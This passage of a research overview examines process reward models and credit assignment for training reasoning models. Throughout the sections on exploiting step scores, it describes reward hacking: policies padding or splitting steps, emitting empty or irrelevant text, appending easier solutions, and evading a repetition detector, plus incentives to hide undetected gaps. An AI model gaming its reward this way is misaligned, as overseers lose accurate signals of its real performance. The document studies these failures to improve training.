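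Rollout labels encourage the same drift. After the last step there is nothing left to complete, so the label records only whether the answer is right. Earlier labels are forecasts of that result, so multiplying them is a mistake. If a ten-step solution has an 80% chance of success after every step, the product of the ten scores is 0.11. Zhang and colleagues found that rollout-trained PRMs selected answers better when they used only the final step's score, while PRMs trained on human or judge labels did better with the product or the minimum of all the step scores.

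### Credit as a change in value

The value of a step depends partly on everything before it, so even a pointless line has a high value if the solution was already promising. The advantage removes this effect by counting only the change in value that the step brings. The table uses the chances of success from the earlier pens examples, and the value is 1 or 0 once the answer is written.

| Response | Value at the start, after step 1, after step 2 | Advantage of step 1 | Advantage of step 2 |
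|---|---|---|---|
| A: 12, then 10 | 0.8, 0.9, 1 | +0.1 | +0.1 |
| B: 14, then 10 | 0.8, 0.25, 1 | −0.55 | +0.75 |
| C: 12, then 9 | 0.8, 0.9, 0 | +0.1 | −0.9 |

For C, these advantages are much better than GRPO's single score for the whole response, because the valid first line gets positive credit and only the slip is penalized. B's first error also gets a penalty, even though the response reaches the correct answer. But the largest reward in the table goes to B's "14 − 4 = 10", which subtracts the wrong discount from the wrong total. An advantage measures only how much a step changes the chance of a correct final answer, and this step turned a probable failure into a success.

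The estimates are also noisy. With eight rollouts before the step and eight after it, the measured difference between 0.8 and 0.9 is typically off by about 0.18, which is more than the true difference of 0.1. A large drop like B's is easier to detect.

To avoid sampling rollouts for every step, *AutoPSV* (2024) trains a model on final answers to estimate the chance of success from any partial solution. It then labels steps by the relative change in that estimate. The estimate would fall by more than two thirds at B's first line, so the method would mark that line as an error if the threshold were set below that drop.

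A developer can also measure the chance of success using a different model from the one being trained. *Rewarding Progress* (2024) uses a separate "prover" policy and credits a step by how much it changes the prover's chance of success. If the policy in training merely restates the question, a capable prover is as likely to succeed before that line as after it, so the line gets no credit. A very weak prover is little use because it fails from almost any starting point. A prover can also be too strong. If it always corrects "14" to "12", the wrong step gets no penalty.

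In principle, any prover leads to the same place. Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, prove that a developer can reward steps by their advantage under any prover at all and still arrive at an optimal policy. The argument rests on a known identity. Let J(π) be the average reward of the policy in training and J(μ) that of the prover. Then

J(π) − J(μ) = the average, over responses written by π, of the sum of their step advantages under μ

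J(μ) is fixed, so the policy with the highest total advantage also has the highest average reward. Maximizing step values doesn't guarantee this, and Jia and colleagues construct a case in which rewarding them leads to a worse policy. The pens example helps explain why. Adding "four pens are two pairs of pens" leaves the chance of success at 0.8, so a policy rewarded by value would receive another 0.8 for the line, even though the line's advantage is zero.

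If the underlying reward counts right answers, the "optimal" policy is the one that gets the most right answers, and the identity does not require its steps to be valid. The result also concerns only where training should end, not how fast it gets there. With a prover that never solves the problem, every advantage before the last step is zero, so the step reward is an ordinary answer check.

### When outcomes are enough in theory

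Jia and colleagues also asked whether learning from one total reward per response needs much more data than learning from a reward for each step, as many researchers had assumed. Their main theorem covers training on a fixed set of responses that an earlier policy generated. The learner has a list of candidate step-reward functions and picks the one whose rewards, summed over each response, best match the recorded totals. It can then train as though it had seen a reward for every step.

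The question is how far the fitted rewards can mislead it about a new policy. With high probability, the error in that policy's average reward is at most a constant times

√(H³ · C · log(M/δ) / n)

where H is the number of steps, n the number of responses in the data, M the number of candidate functions and δ the allowed chance that the bound fails. C measures coverage, which is how well the data represents what the new policy does. For each step in each situation, one divides how often the new policy takes it by how often the old policy did. If the new policy takes a step in 30% of its responses and the old one took it in 3%, the ratio is 10. C is the largest such ratio. If the new policy takes a step that the old one never took, C is infinite and the bound is useless.

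C is useful because it compares single steps rather than complete responses. Suppose a new policy is twice as likely as the old one to make a certain choice at each of 20 steps, and that earlier choices do not affect the situation at later steps. The ratio of new to old probabilities is 2 for any single step, but 2²⁰, or about a million, for a response that makes the choice every time.

Errors in step rewards can cancel in the total, as when the reward is too high for an early step and too low for a later one. Jia and colleagues show that such cancellation is limited when many different openings lead to the same situation and many different endings follow it. An error in one ending cannot cancel different errors in all the openings, so some of the totals will be wrong.

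Under good coverage, outcomes are statistically no harder to learn from than step rewards, apart from factors that grow as a power of the number of steps. Jia and colleagues infer that any gap seen in practice probably comes from the algorithms. That is plausible for robots and games, where different paths often lead to the same position, but less convincing for language models, because the situation a model faces is the whole text so far, and two different openings never merge into the same text. Coverage of steps then amounts to coverage of complete responses, as Jia and colleagues acknowledge, so the large saving disappears.

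Practice may differ from the theorem for other reasons. The theorem assumes that the true reward function is among the candidates. It concerns how much information the data contain, and GRPO may not extract that information efficiently. It also treats the outcome as the sum of the step rewards. An answer check fits that assumption if the last step earns 1 or 0 and every other step earns 0, but recovering those rewards would give no information about the earlier lines. A human mark for "4 × 3 = 14" adds information, and results about dividing up the answer's reward do not show that the mark is unnecessary.

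A follow-up paper, *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Jia and colleagues, 2025), studies learners that gather new data as they go. When some fixed spread of data could cover every policy under consideration reasonably well, learning from outcomes again needs only a modest factor more data than learning from step rewards. But the researchers also construct two-step problems, with rewards that depend on d features, where the number of attempts needed grows roughly as d² with step rewards but exponentially in d with outcomes alone. A learner that sees only outcomes also can't always fit step rewards first and explore afterwards, because a wrong fit may steer it away from the data that would correct it.

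### Newer ways to place the credit

*The Weakest Link Tells It All* (Jia, Fang and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to train a PRM from final answers alone. It treats a chain of reasoning as wrong if any step is wrong. After each step, the PRM estimates the probability that the solution already contains an error. A weighted average that favors higher estimates then gives one prediction for the whole response. For instance, estimates of 0.1 and 0.9 combine to 0.65 at the setting used in the main experiments. Training compares this prediction with the answer label, so after a wrong answer most of the adjustment goes to the highest estimate. Using only the highest estimate failed because the PRM soon gave meaningful scores only at the last step, like an ORM.

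With the same 7-billion-parameter starting model and the same responses, the method reached an average F1 of 40.2 on ProcessBench, compared with 27.8 for Monte Carlo labels and 38.1 for the next-best method. The team chose the weighting using the MATH part of ProcessBench, so the comparison slightly favours their method. They say it still trails PRMs trained on human step labels.

Another of their experiments suggests why. They took human step marks from PRM800K and reduced them to one verdict per solution, which was "wrong" if any step was wrong. Their best version trained on those verdicts came close to a PRM trained on the full step marks. The starting model was different, so the result is not directly comparable with the 40.2. But it suggests that a method can recover much of the information about where an error is from a single verdict, if that verdict comes from someone who read the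 steps. An answer key labels all of B as free of error, and no weighting can correct that label.

In *InT* (Yang, Bai and colleagues, 2026), a model compares its own wrong response with a reference solution, finds the first wrong step and writes a replacement for that step alone. The researchers tried this on 334 problems that a 4-billion-parameter model had failed in all 128 attempts. Continuing from the original faulty step succeeded in 0.07% of rollouts, and continuing from the replacement in 1.56%. They then trained the model to imitate the replacement together with the correct steps before it, and followed this with ordinary answer-only reinforcement learning. On 40 olympiad-level problems from IMO-AnswerBench, the model got 25.6% right, compared with 23.5% after reinforcement learning alone and 11.7% before this training.

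The repairs depend heavily on the reference solution. When the model had to propose replacements without one, the success rate from the repaired step was only 0.17%. Many training problems come with written solutions, but a written solution contains far more information than a final answer.

In *ConsensusBench*, Yan, Tan and colleagues (2026) look for intermediate results that different correct solutions share. In the pens problem, the total of 12 would be one such result. A language model extracts these results in advance, and during training a program checks how many appear in a response. In one version, half the reward depends on the answer and half on the intermediate results. Response A would get 1, B and C 0.5 each, and D 0. A sound solution that spreads the discount over the pens and computes 4 × 2.50 would also get only 0.5, because 12 never appears in it. Each response still gets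 a single number, so this is partial credit within a whole-response reward.

The best results came from rewarding only the intermediate results at first and only the final answer later. This schedule raised a 4-billion-parameter model's accuracy on MATH-500 from 58.4% to 66.6% when added to DAPO, a relative of GRPO, but lowered accuracy on the easier GSM8K from 92.1% to 83.0% when added to GRPO itself.

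*Credit Assignment Has Been Addressed via Decision Models* (Fan, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) uses a separate general-purpose model to score each action an agent takes. The model answers yes/no questions with probabilities, and the score is its estimate of whether the action made progress. Training compares this score with the scores of other actions on the same task and adds the result to the usual advantage. This provides a training signal even when every attempt fails, as happened on 9 of the 16 household tasks in the first round of training.

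A 1.5-billion-parameter agent trained this way completed 90.0% of simulated household tasks in familiar rooms, compared with 66.3% under GRPO. On a simulated shopping site, the figures were 72.2% and 59.1%. The agent reached 80% on the household tasks by training round 70, a level GRPO did not reach in 150 rounds. The judging model is told whether the whole attempt succeeded, so its scores are not independent of the outcome. It also scores usefulness, a criterion that suits household tasks better than proofs.

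### When the record cannot settle the credit

In some cases, no method can work out a step's credit from the text, the action and the outcome. Zhang proves this with a small example in the 2026 survey of credit assignment. The example can be illustrated with an agent that either reloads a shared file before editing it or doesn't. Half the time, another program has changed the file, but the agent's log doesn't record this. Something outside the log makes the agent reload exactly when the file has changed, and every attempt succeeds.

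| | File changed | File unchanged |
|---|---|---|
| Agent reloads | Always succeeds | Never observed |
| Agent does not reload | Never observed | Always succeeds |

The credit for reloading depends on two cases that nobody has observed: editing a changed file without reloading it, and reloading an unchanged file. If the first would fail and the second would be harmless, always reloading would succeed every time and never reloading only half the time, so reloading deserves a credit of +0.5. If instead the change didn't matter and reloading an unchanged file would erase the agent's unsaved work, the credit is −0.5. Both possibilities produce identical logs, so collecting more logs would not reveal even whether reloading helps or harms.

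Zhang also proves that a developer can get an unbiased estimate of an action's credit by experiment: restore the same state, try each action, treat everything afterwards alike and average the difference in reward. Rollouts do roughly this for written reasoning, because the text so far is nearly the whole state. For an agent, putting the old text back into the model does not restore a file, a database or a web page.

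Even a perfect experiment of this kind measures only how a step affects the outcome. If a model simplifies 16/64 by striking out both 6s, it gets the correct answer, 1/4, every time. The step therefore has the same value and advantage as dividing top and bottom by 16, however many rollouts a program samples. Credit from final answers can help a policy reach right answers sooner by identifying steps that raise the chance of success, but it doesn't independently check that those steps are valid. Another problem may reveal the error, since striking out the 6s in 36/64 gives 3/4 instead of 9/16. But if a flaw never changes an answer in the training set, only a grader that inspects the reasoning can penalise it.

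## How do models exploit step scores?

DeepSeek tried training with a PRM while developing R1, which it released in January 2025, but abandoned the approach. The current version of *DeepSeek-R1* gives three reasons. First, it is hard to define a step in general reasoning. Second, it is hard to judge whether a step is correct, because labels from models may be poor and people can't produce enough of them. Third, a learned PRM "inevitably leads to reward hacking", meaning the policy raises its score without getting better at the task. Retraining the PRM to keep up takes more computing power and complicates the whole process. The paper adds that these failures don't prove PRMs unworkable, and that a PRM is good at ranking finished responses.

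Later experiments mostly support "inevitably" when a PRM is the only source of reward, though it was a strong word to base on one company's experience. The experiments also show that exploitation has two sources. A PRM can misjudge steps, and the rule that combines the step scores can reward the wrong thing even when every score is accurate.

### Sums, averages and minimums

The pens problem shows how much the rule matters. Suppose a PRM gives response C 0.9 for its valid first line and 0.2 for its slip. The policy can add "four pens are two pairs of pens", which is true but useless, and earn another 0.9.

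| Response | Step scores | Sum | Average | Minimum | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C as written | 0.9, 0.2 | 1.1 | 0.55 | 0.2 | 0.18 |
| C with the useless line added | 0.9, 0.9, 0.2 | 2.0 | 0.67 | 0.2 | 0.16 |
| The useless line alone | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |

Adding the useless line nearly doubles the sum of the step scores and raises their average. It doesn't raise the minimum or the product, but a policy can raise both by writing that line and stopping there.

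Reinforcement learning normally credits each step with the sum of its own score and all later scores. In *Stop Summation*, Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025) tested this with a PRM trained on the human labels in PRM800K. One of their training examples is a response to a question about rotating a complex number. In the first three steps the model thinks about the problem, and in the other six it tries to solve it. The PRM gave negative scores to the wrong steps.

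| Step | PRM score | Credit under the sum | Credit under a softened minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (thinking) | 0.97 | 2.54 | −0.14 |
| 2 (thinking) | 0.75 | 1.57 | −0.19 |
| 3 (thinking) | 0.99 | 0.82 | −0.23 |
| 4 (solving) | 0.90 | −0.17 | −0.27 |
| 5 (solving) | −0.53 | −1.07 | −0.32 |
| 6 (solving) | 0.70 | −0.54 | −0.21 |
| 7 (solving) | −0.70 | −1.24 | −0.25 |
| 8 (solving) | −0.22 | −0.54 | −0.08 |
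| 9 (solving) | −0.32 | −0.32 | −0.05 |

The PRM's scores look reasonable, but summing them makes all three thinking steps more likely and all six solving steps less likely. The model learned to think about problems without solving them. Training collapsed at training step 25, even in a run that also checked final answers on a tenth of the problems. By training step 80, average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks had fallen from 39.5% before training to about 30%.

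Their method, PURE, replaces the sum with a minimum. Every step up to and including the worst one gets the worst step's score, and later steps get zero. In the example, steps 1 to 7 would each get −0.70. In practice, the researchers first reweight each score rᵢ:

rᵢ* = rᵢ · exp(−rᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(−rⱼ/T)

They then add up the new scores as before. The weighting gives low scores more weight, and as T approaches zero the result approaches the minimum score. The table uses T = 1, which puts the largest penalty on step 5, the first wrong step. Under the minimum, credit no longer grows with the number of steps, so a model gains nothing by padding its response.

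With this rule, a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model trained on PRM scores alone averaged 49.3%, compared with 48.3% for answer-only training, and reached the same accuracy on MATH-500 in about 30% of the training steps. Combining the PRM with answer checks on 800 of the 8,000 training problems raised the average to 53.3%. Most of the combination's gain over answer-only training came from one test, AMC23, where it scored 82.5% compared with 60.0%. On the other four benchmarks, it averaged 46.0%, compared with 45.3% for answer-only training. The combination also beat answer-only training on two other models by about three to four points, and those gains did not depend on AMC23.

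These figures come from the best saved version of each model, so they make a method that fails later look better than it is. With the PRM as the only reward, the model began exploiting it again at training step 270. PRM scores rose while the share of right answers fell sharply. Cheng and colleagues saw this in every PRM-only run. The responses shrank to irrelevant phrases such as "Thank you" or "Happy Birthday", or to nothing. The PRM scores each step from the text so far, so its scores can't reflect that no solution follows. The run with answer checks on 800 problems stayed stable.

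### Splitting and merging steps

An average invites a different exploit. Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues (2025), in *ScalePRM*, trained a PRM that explains its judgement of each step before marking it, then gives a verdict on the whole solution. In one of their reward designs, a response in the required format earns

0.4 × (share of steps marked correct) + 0.6 × (verdict, 1 or 0)

This is a whole-response reward, although it depends partly on step marks. During training, the policy began to split simple operations into many small steps. Its solution to one problem grew from 19 steps at training step 80 to 39 at training step 270. Both versions reach the right answer. The earlier one converts 17 in base b to b + 7 in one line. The later one uses three lines to introduce the number, write it as 1 · b + 7, and simplify that to b + 7.

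Suppose that each version contained one wrong step. The share of correct steps would be 18/19, or 0.947, in the short version and 38/39, or 0.974, in the long one, so the score would rise even though nothing had improved. The 0.4 weighting cuts the difference to about 0.011, but GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation. If every response in a group gets the same verdict, and half are short and half are long, the short ones get an advantage of −1 and the long ones +1, which is the same gap as between wrong and right answers in the first pens example.

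A better PRM wouldn't solve this, because the extra lines are correct. Students can also complete steps without doing the reasoning, by clicking through a tutoring program's hints. This reward design did worst of the four that Rahman and colleagues compared.

The best-performing design gave step-level credit by starting with an advantage based on the PRM's verdict and setting it to zero wherever the verdict and the step's mark disagreed. It therefore didn't penalise valid steps in failed solutions or reward wrong steps in successful ones. This design averaged 44.0% on three benchmarks, compared with 41.1% when the same PRM gave only a verdict and 38% for answer-only training. But without a penalty on the number of steps, its solutions also kept getting longer. The PRM found few errors in the long solutions, so it rarely withheld credit.

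Another design divided each step's score by the number of steps, so a correct step earned 0.1 in a ten-step solution and 1 if it was the only step. The policy learned to put its whole solution into one step.

Cheng and colleagues got the same behaviour from a poorly chosen baseline, the amount that training subtracts to compare a response with others in its group. They subtracted the other responses' average step score from each step's score. Suppose that average is 0.05, and two responses each have a total score of 0.5, one with ten steps and the other with one. Subtracting 0.05 per step leaves the ten-step response with 0 and the one-step response with 0.45. The model eventually wrote a single, enormously long step, which defeats the purpose of scoring steps. A baseline that counts tokens instead of steps removed the bias towards fewer steps.

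That accident shows a risk of step-count penalties, an obvious remedy for padding. The faulty baseline in effect penalized extra steps, and it pushed the model from one exploit into another. Rahman and colleagues blame missing step penalties for both the growing solutions and the single-step ones, but they did not isolate the effect of adding a penalty, so the evidence for this remedy is thin.

### Do PRMs respond to validity or to style?

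*Reward Under Attack* (Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues, 2026) tested two 7-billion-parameter PRMs by editing solutions and measuring how much the scores changed, on a scale from 0 to 1. One was the Qwen team's PRM, trained on the filtered labels that had given good results on ProcessBench, and the other was from the company Skywork. A good PRM's score should stay the same when only the wording changes and drop sharply when the logic is broken.

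| Edit | Qwen, average change | Skywork, average change |
|---|---|---|
| Solution rephrased | −0.01 | −0.02 |
| Solution made wordier | −0.01 | −0.03 |
| Solution made more concise | −0.01 | −0.04 |
| Numbers in the question changed, solution left alone | −0.85 | −0.45 |
| Unfounded assumption inserted | −0.78 | −0.15 |
| Question replaced by an unrelated one | −0.32 | −0.20 |
| Question removed | −0.07 | −0.20 |

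Both PRMs passed the wording tests. They responded unevenly to broken logic, with a wide spread around the averages. Among solutions with an invented assumption, Qwen's PRM gave some almost no penalty and others the maximum. The paper is also inconsistent about swapped questions. Its discussion says that Skywork's PRM detects them and Qwen's mostly doesn't, but the average drop is larger for Qwen's.

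The table doesn't support Tiwari and colleagues' sweeping conclusion that PRMs detect fluency rather than verify reasoning, since a pure fluency detector would not lower its score by 0.85 when only the numbers in the question change. In their more worrying training experiments, they trained a 1.5-billion-parameter policy on 2024 AIME problems with GRPO, using only PRM scores as the reward.

With a smaller Skywork PRM, the reward rose from about 0.1 to above 0.8, while accuracy never exceeded 4%. The researchers then had the trained policy's solutions to 2025 AIME problems rephrased without changing the mathematics, and the average score fell from 0.641 to 0.472. The policy had averaged 0.246 before training, so 0.169 of the 0.395 gain, or 43%, depended on wording. The rest of the gain remained after rephrasing, but that doesn't mean the reasoning had improved, because nearly all the answers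 were still wrong.

These results are consistent with the earlier finding that ordinary rephrasing barely changes the score. Ordinary edits aren't chosen to raise the PRM's score, but training samples many phrasings and reinforces those that score well, so it can find high-scoring phrases that random edits miss. Rewarding how reasoning looks can also make it less informative to readers.

With Qwen's PRM, the reward reached 1.0 within 100 training steps and accuracy fell to zero. The policy had learned to write one sentence saying it would solve the problem step by step, and then stop. The reward was the lowest step score, so this is the same case as the last row of the pens table. A PRM that is good at finding errors in complete solutions can still be a poor reward, because it can give a high score to a response that has no mathematics and therefore no errors.

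The test was harsh because a model this small can solve hardly any AIME problems, so it had few legitimate ways to raise its score. A stronger policy on easier problems might improve for longer before exploitation dominated, as it did in the work of Cheng and colleagues.

### Letting the answer check decide first

A developer with an answer key can limit when the PRM affects training. In *VeriGate* (May 2026), the answer check alone sets the advantages when a group contains both right and wrong answers, as in ordinary GRPO. If every answer is wrong, the answer check gives them all the same reward, which leaves GRPO no signal, so the method uses the PRM. Each step's credit is then the sum of its own score and all later scores, relative to the average across the group. If every answer is right, the method doesn't use the PRM.

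The researchers also removed the gate, and separately replaced the step-level credit with one number per response, the product of its step scores. Average accuracy on six benchmarks, for a 1.5-billion-parameter model, was:

| How the policy receives the PRM's scores | PRM alone | With the answer gate |
|---|---|---|
| One number per response | 10.0% | 26.7% |
| A separate number for each step | 21.7% | 27.8% |

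Ordinary GRPO averaged 24.8%, so the PRM made the model worse without the gate and better with it. Step-level credit made a large difference when the PRM alone determined the reward, but only about one point once the gate was in place. The paper's headline gains of about 20% for this model and 12% for a 7-billion-parameter one are relative; average accuracy rose by 3.0 and 1.6 percentage points. Dr. GRPO, a variant that corrects a bias in GRPO, reached 26.6% on the smaller model without a PRM.

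With the gate, training relies on the PRM's scores for the hardest problems, where they are least reliable. Before training, the smaller model got every sampled answer wrong on 46% of MATH problems and 83% of problems in a harder set. The PRM's scores matched correctness reasonably well on MATH-500 but much less well on the harder set, where many correct solutions got low scores.

The paper offers a proof that a model cannot exploit step scores through a habit that shifts or scales the credit for every step in a group in the same way. Advantages are calculated relative to the group's average and spread, so they stay the same. The proof doesn't cover a habit that appears in only some of the responses. For example, if step scores are positive, padding a response with easy lines still gives it a larger sum at its first step.

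In another test, the researchers scored the trained policies' responses with a second PRM, *Math-Shepherd*. The policy trained on products averaged 0.51 from the PRM used in its training but 0.03 from *Math-Shepherd*. The VeriGate policy averaged 0.20 and 0.14. Fewer than 2% of either policy's answers were right. The first policy had evidently learned what one particular PRM rewards. The researchers also take the result as a sign that VeriGate improves reasoning, but *Math-Shepherd* scores are weak evidence of that, since a PRM trained on *Math-Shepherd* labels had missed the error in nearly all false positives.

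### Replacing the learned judge with a program

A simple check can stop some exploits. When Rahman and colleagues put no limits on format, their policies learned to follow a failed attempt with the solution to an easier, unrelated problem. The reward models gave the second solution full marks, and test accuracy fell almost to zero. This happened within 50 to 100 training steps with PRMs and after about 400 with an ORM. A program that required exactly one final answer, with nothing after it, stopped the exploit.

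Checking the reasoning itself is harder, but some problems allow it. Pisano and Navigli (2026), in *Process Reward Models Meet Planning*, used puzzles such as the Tower of Hanoi, in which every step is a move with exact rules. A planning program labels each move:

| Kind of move | Label |
|---|---|
| Breaks the rules | 0 |
| Makes the goal unreachable | 0.25 |
| Forces a return to an earlier position | 0.5 |
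| Valid, but not part of any shortest solution | 0.75 |
| Part of a shortest solution | 1 |

The lowest label marks a step as incorrect, while the other four measure how useful a valid step is. The method produced about a million labelled steps without human markers or sampled rollouts. Pisano and Navigli report that adding these steps to PRM800K and *Math-Shepherd* data improved PRMs, especially outside mathematics. But the resulting PRMs are still learned models, so a policy could exploit their mistakes.

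A developer can avoid that problem by using the program itself as the judge. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Bhat, 2026) does this for tasks such as calling software tools, where a program can check whether a call has the right form. The method builds a separate program around the language model without changing the model's weights, so it doesn't show how a model would respond to training on such rewards.

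Exact checks would remove errors of judgement but not the problems with combining step scores. "Four pens are two pairs of pens" would pass any validity test, and a policy rewarded for its share of valid steps could still write hundreds of lines like it. A label for usefulness, like the planner's, is a better defence against padding.

### How answer-only rewards compare

Models can exploit answer-only rewards too. These rewards give full credit to false positives such as response B, and the answer check can accept responses that nobody would want. In one run that combined answer checks with double-weighted step scores, Cheng and colleagues saw long, highly repetitive responses begin to pass the answer check, and training collapsed within five updates. The PRM failed to detect the repetition because its training data contained no similar examples. When the researchers gave no reward to responses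 flagged by a repetition detector, the model learned to repeat itself in ways the detector missed.

DeepSeek objected to learned outcome models as well as step scores, and kept both out of its reasoning tasks. For general tasks such as writing, it used learned models of human preference, but only in the last 400 of the 1,700 training steps in the final stage, because longer use led to reward hacking. Rahman and colleagues' ORM also failed, so a learned judge can be exploited even when it scores whole responses.

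A policy that exploits a sound answer check still has to produce the right answer, so its accuracy can hold up while its reasoning stays flawed. A policy that exploits a PRM can lose both accuracy and sound reasoning, as happened to the policy that earned full marks for an opening sentence.

Until that happens, a PRM can teach more than an answer key does. Rahman and colleagues trained a PRM without any answer key, and a policy trained with it scored 47.4% on six benchmarks, compared with 43.9% for answer-only training. The policy received one verdict per response from the PRM, though these scores count only right answers. Known answers are the best-supported safeguard in these experiments, but proofs and clinical notes don't have them.

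## Can one grade judge a whole argument?

In DeepSeekMath-V2 (November 2025), Shao and colleagues first trained a model to read a whole proof and give it a single grade. They then used its grades to train another model to write proofs.

### Training the grader

The team collected 17,503 contest problems that ask for a proof. An earlier DeepSeek model wrote attempts, and mathematical experts graded a sample of them 1, 0.5 or 0. The grading model, which DeepSeek calls a verifier, then learned through GRPO to write an analysis that lists any faults and ends with a grade. If the experts' grade is s and the verifier's is s′, the verifier earns

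1 − |s′ − s|

provided that its analysis is in the required format. An exact match earns 1, and calling a fatally flawed proof complete earns 0.

For the verifier, this is an answer-only reward because it depends on the grade, which is the verifier's final answer, and not on the analysis, which is its reasoning. Suppose the verifier reads response B, which goes wrong at "4 × 3 = 14", and gives it 0 because it wrongly thinks the pens cost 5 pounds each. The verifier earns the full reward because the grade is correct, even though response B doesn't contain the error the verifier described.

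Shao and colleagues recognised this as a critical weakness. Guessing a proof's grade is also much easier than guessing the answer to most mathematics problems, because there are only three possible grades. A verifier that gave every proof 0.5 would always earn at least half the maximum reward.

### A grader for the grader

DeepSeek's remedy was a second grader, the meta-verifier. Experts read the verifier's analyses and scored them 0, 0.5 or 1, according to whether the faults they listed were real and justified the grade. The meta-verifier learned to predict those scores. DeepSeek multiplied the verifier's reward by the meta-verifier's score, so an analysis that scored 0 for invented faults received no reward, even if the grade was right. The average quality of the analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while the grades remained equally accurate.

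That improvement is less certain than it looks, because the meta-verifier supplied both the training reward and the measurement. Policies can learn to exploit a learned judge, so expert scores from before and after training would have been better evidence. The meta-verifier also learned only from scores, so it could give the right score for a wrong reason, as could any further grader trained the same way.

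The arrangement still makes sense because checking whether a named fault exists is easier than finding it in a long proof. Shao and colleagues report that models also need fewer examples to learn the checking task.

The two graders eventually replaced the human markers. The verifier wrote several analyses of each new proof, and the meta-verifier checked those that reported faults. If the meta-verifier confirmed enough of the analyses that gave the lowest grade, the proof received that grade. If it confirmed none of the reported faults, the proof received a 1. DeepSeek discarded the remaining proofs or sent them to experts. In the last two rounds of training, this process supplied all the labels, and in quality checks they agreed well with expert judgement.

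### Rewarding the writer for finding its own faults

When DeepSeek asked a model to write a proof and assess it in one go, the model tended to call the proof correct even when the verifier easily found faults. The writer's reward therefore covers both tasks:

reward = 0.76 × proof grade + 0.24 × (accuracy of self-grade × quality of self-analysis)

The verifier supplies the proof grade. The accuracy term is 1 minus the difference between that grade and the writer's own, and the quality term checks whether the faults in the self-analysis are real. If the self-analysis gets full marks for quality, the rewards are:

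| Verifier's grade for the proof | Writer's own grade | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.62 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.24 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.00 |

A model that can't solve a problem gets a higher reward if it admits this, but a sound proof gets a much higher reward than an accurate admission of failure. So the best strategy is to find and fix faults before finishing.

However, the second term rewards agreement with the verifier, so the reward encourages honesty only about faults the verifier detects. Suppose the verifier misses a gap and gives the proof a score of 1. A writer that reports the gap and gives itself 0.5 earns at most 0.88, while one that calls the proof complete can earn 1.

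### What the proofs achieved

For the hardest problems, DeepSeek combined the trained model with an extensive search. The model wrote 64 proofs for each problem and analysed each proof 64 times, for a total of 4,096 analyses before any revision. It then revised the best proofs using the analyses in which it had found faults. The search ended when a proof passed all 64 analyses, or after 16 rounds.

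Experts graded the highest-scoring proofs. On the 2024 Putnam, an undergraduate competition, the model scored 118 out of 120, compared with 90 for the best human entrant. It also solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. On problems it did not fully solve, it usually identified the real faults in its own proofs.

Repeated checking helps most when the verifier's mistakes are random. If the verifier detects a particular flaw in only 5% of readings, and the readings are independent, all 64 readings will miss it about 4% of the time. More readings won't catch a kind of flaw that the verifier never detects. The experts' grades are therefore much better evidence than DeepSeek's other comparison, in which the model outscored GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on 91 problems with DeepSeek's own verifier as the judge.

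The contest results show that a model can learn to write rigorous proofs without a score for each step, provided the grader reads the reasoning. Mang and colleagues found similar evidence on a smaller scale with their rubric reward. But DeepSeek did not train a version with step-level credit, so nobody knows whether that would have worked better or needed less computing power. In the small experiment by Lightman and colleagues, where the same grader supplied both kinds of label, step labels produced better reward models than single verdicts on whole solutions.

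DeepSeek's system also uses information about where a proof fails. During the search, the model reads the verifier's written analysis of the faults and uses it to revise the proof, although the training update uses only one number.

AI systems have since gone far beyond contest problems. The best system of mid-2026 scored six or seven out of ten on the test described in Scientific American's *AI scores a 'C–' on its hardest math test yet*. Soon after, an internal OpenAI model proved that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow can blow up in finite time under a smooth outside force. *anaguma's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread, relays the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster's account of hearing about the proof from OpenAI researchers. In November, AI helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) mentions a proof that came through Anthropic's Claude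 but leaves discussion of it for a later post.

The Riemann proof is in Lean, a formal language for proofs. A program checks every line of a Lean proof against exact rules and either accepts or rejects the whole. That verdict is also a single grade for a complete argument, but it doesn't depend on a trained model's judgment. People still have to confirm that the formal statement matches what they meant, and most arguments outside mathematics can't be written in a language like Lean.

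### Right verdicts, wrong reasons

The weakness that DeepSeek found in its verifier is common in models that judge ordinary writing. *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studied models that compare two responses, list their reasons and pick the better response. The researchers broke human experts' explanations into separate points and measured the share of these points that each model's reasons matched. Each reason could match only one human point, so one vague complaint couldn't count several times.

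In one case, a user wanted advertisements for something called "Tips", with a limit of 100 characters. The experts preferred the second of two responses, mainly because the first left out the name and exceeded the limit. OpenAI's o3 also chose the second response and matched three of the experts' four points. The smaller o3-mini made the same choice but matched none of the four points. It praised the response's emoji and the heading "Under 100 Characters" without checking the length.

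Across the whole test, o3 and o3-mini picked the experts' choice about equally often, but o3-mini matched almost 50% fewer of the experts' points. The best of the 19 models matched only about 40% of them.

Two careful readers can prefer the same response for different reasons, so a low score doesn't prove that a model's reasons are bad. Wang and colleagues call a right verdict with wrong reasons "deceptive alignment", a term that usually describes a model pretending to behave well during training. Their experiments don't test for intent to deceive, and careless grading explains the results well enough.

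They also trained graders with GRPO, using one of two rewards. The first depended only on the verdict. The second multiplied the verdict reward by a score for matching the experts' reasons, with more credit for putting those reasons first.

| Grader | Experts' points matched, general tasks | Experts' points matched, creative writing | Reasons that praise one response without comparing |
|---|---|---|---|
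| Before this training | 25.1% | 23.9% | 17.8% |
| Reward for the verdict | 21.1% | 16.8% | 62.0% |
| Reward for verdict and reasons | 37.2% | 25.3% | 0.05% |

The grader trained only on verdicts stopped citing specific evidence and relied on more superficial cues. Both graders earned nearly the same reward for their verdicts during training, so comparing the verdicts alone would not have revealed this difference.

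Graders that gave better reasons also gave more accurate verdicts on new material. On two public tests of graders, the 30-billion-parameter model averaged 84.6% accuracy when trained with the combined reward and 80.3% with the verdict reward. The researchers then used each of these graders to train another model. The model trained with the combined-reward grader scored 69.1% on creative writing, compared with 62.0% for the model trained with the verdict-reward grader. The gain on difficult general prompts was about two points, within the margin of error.

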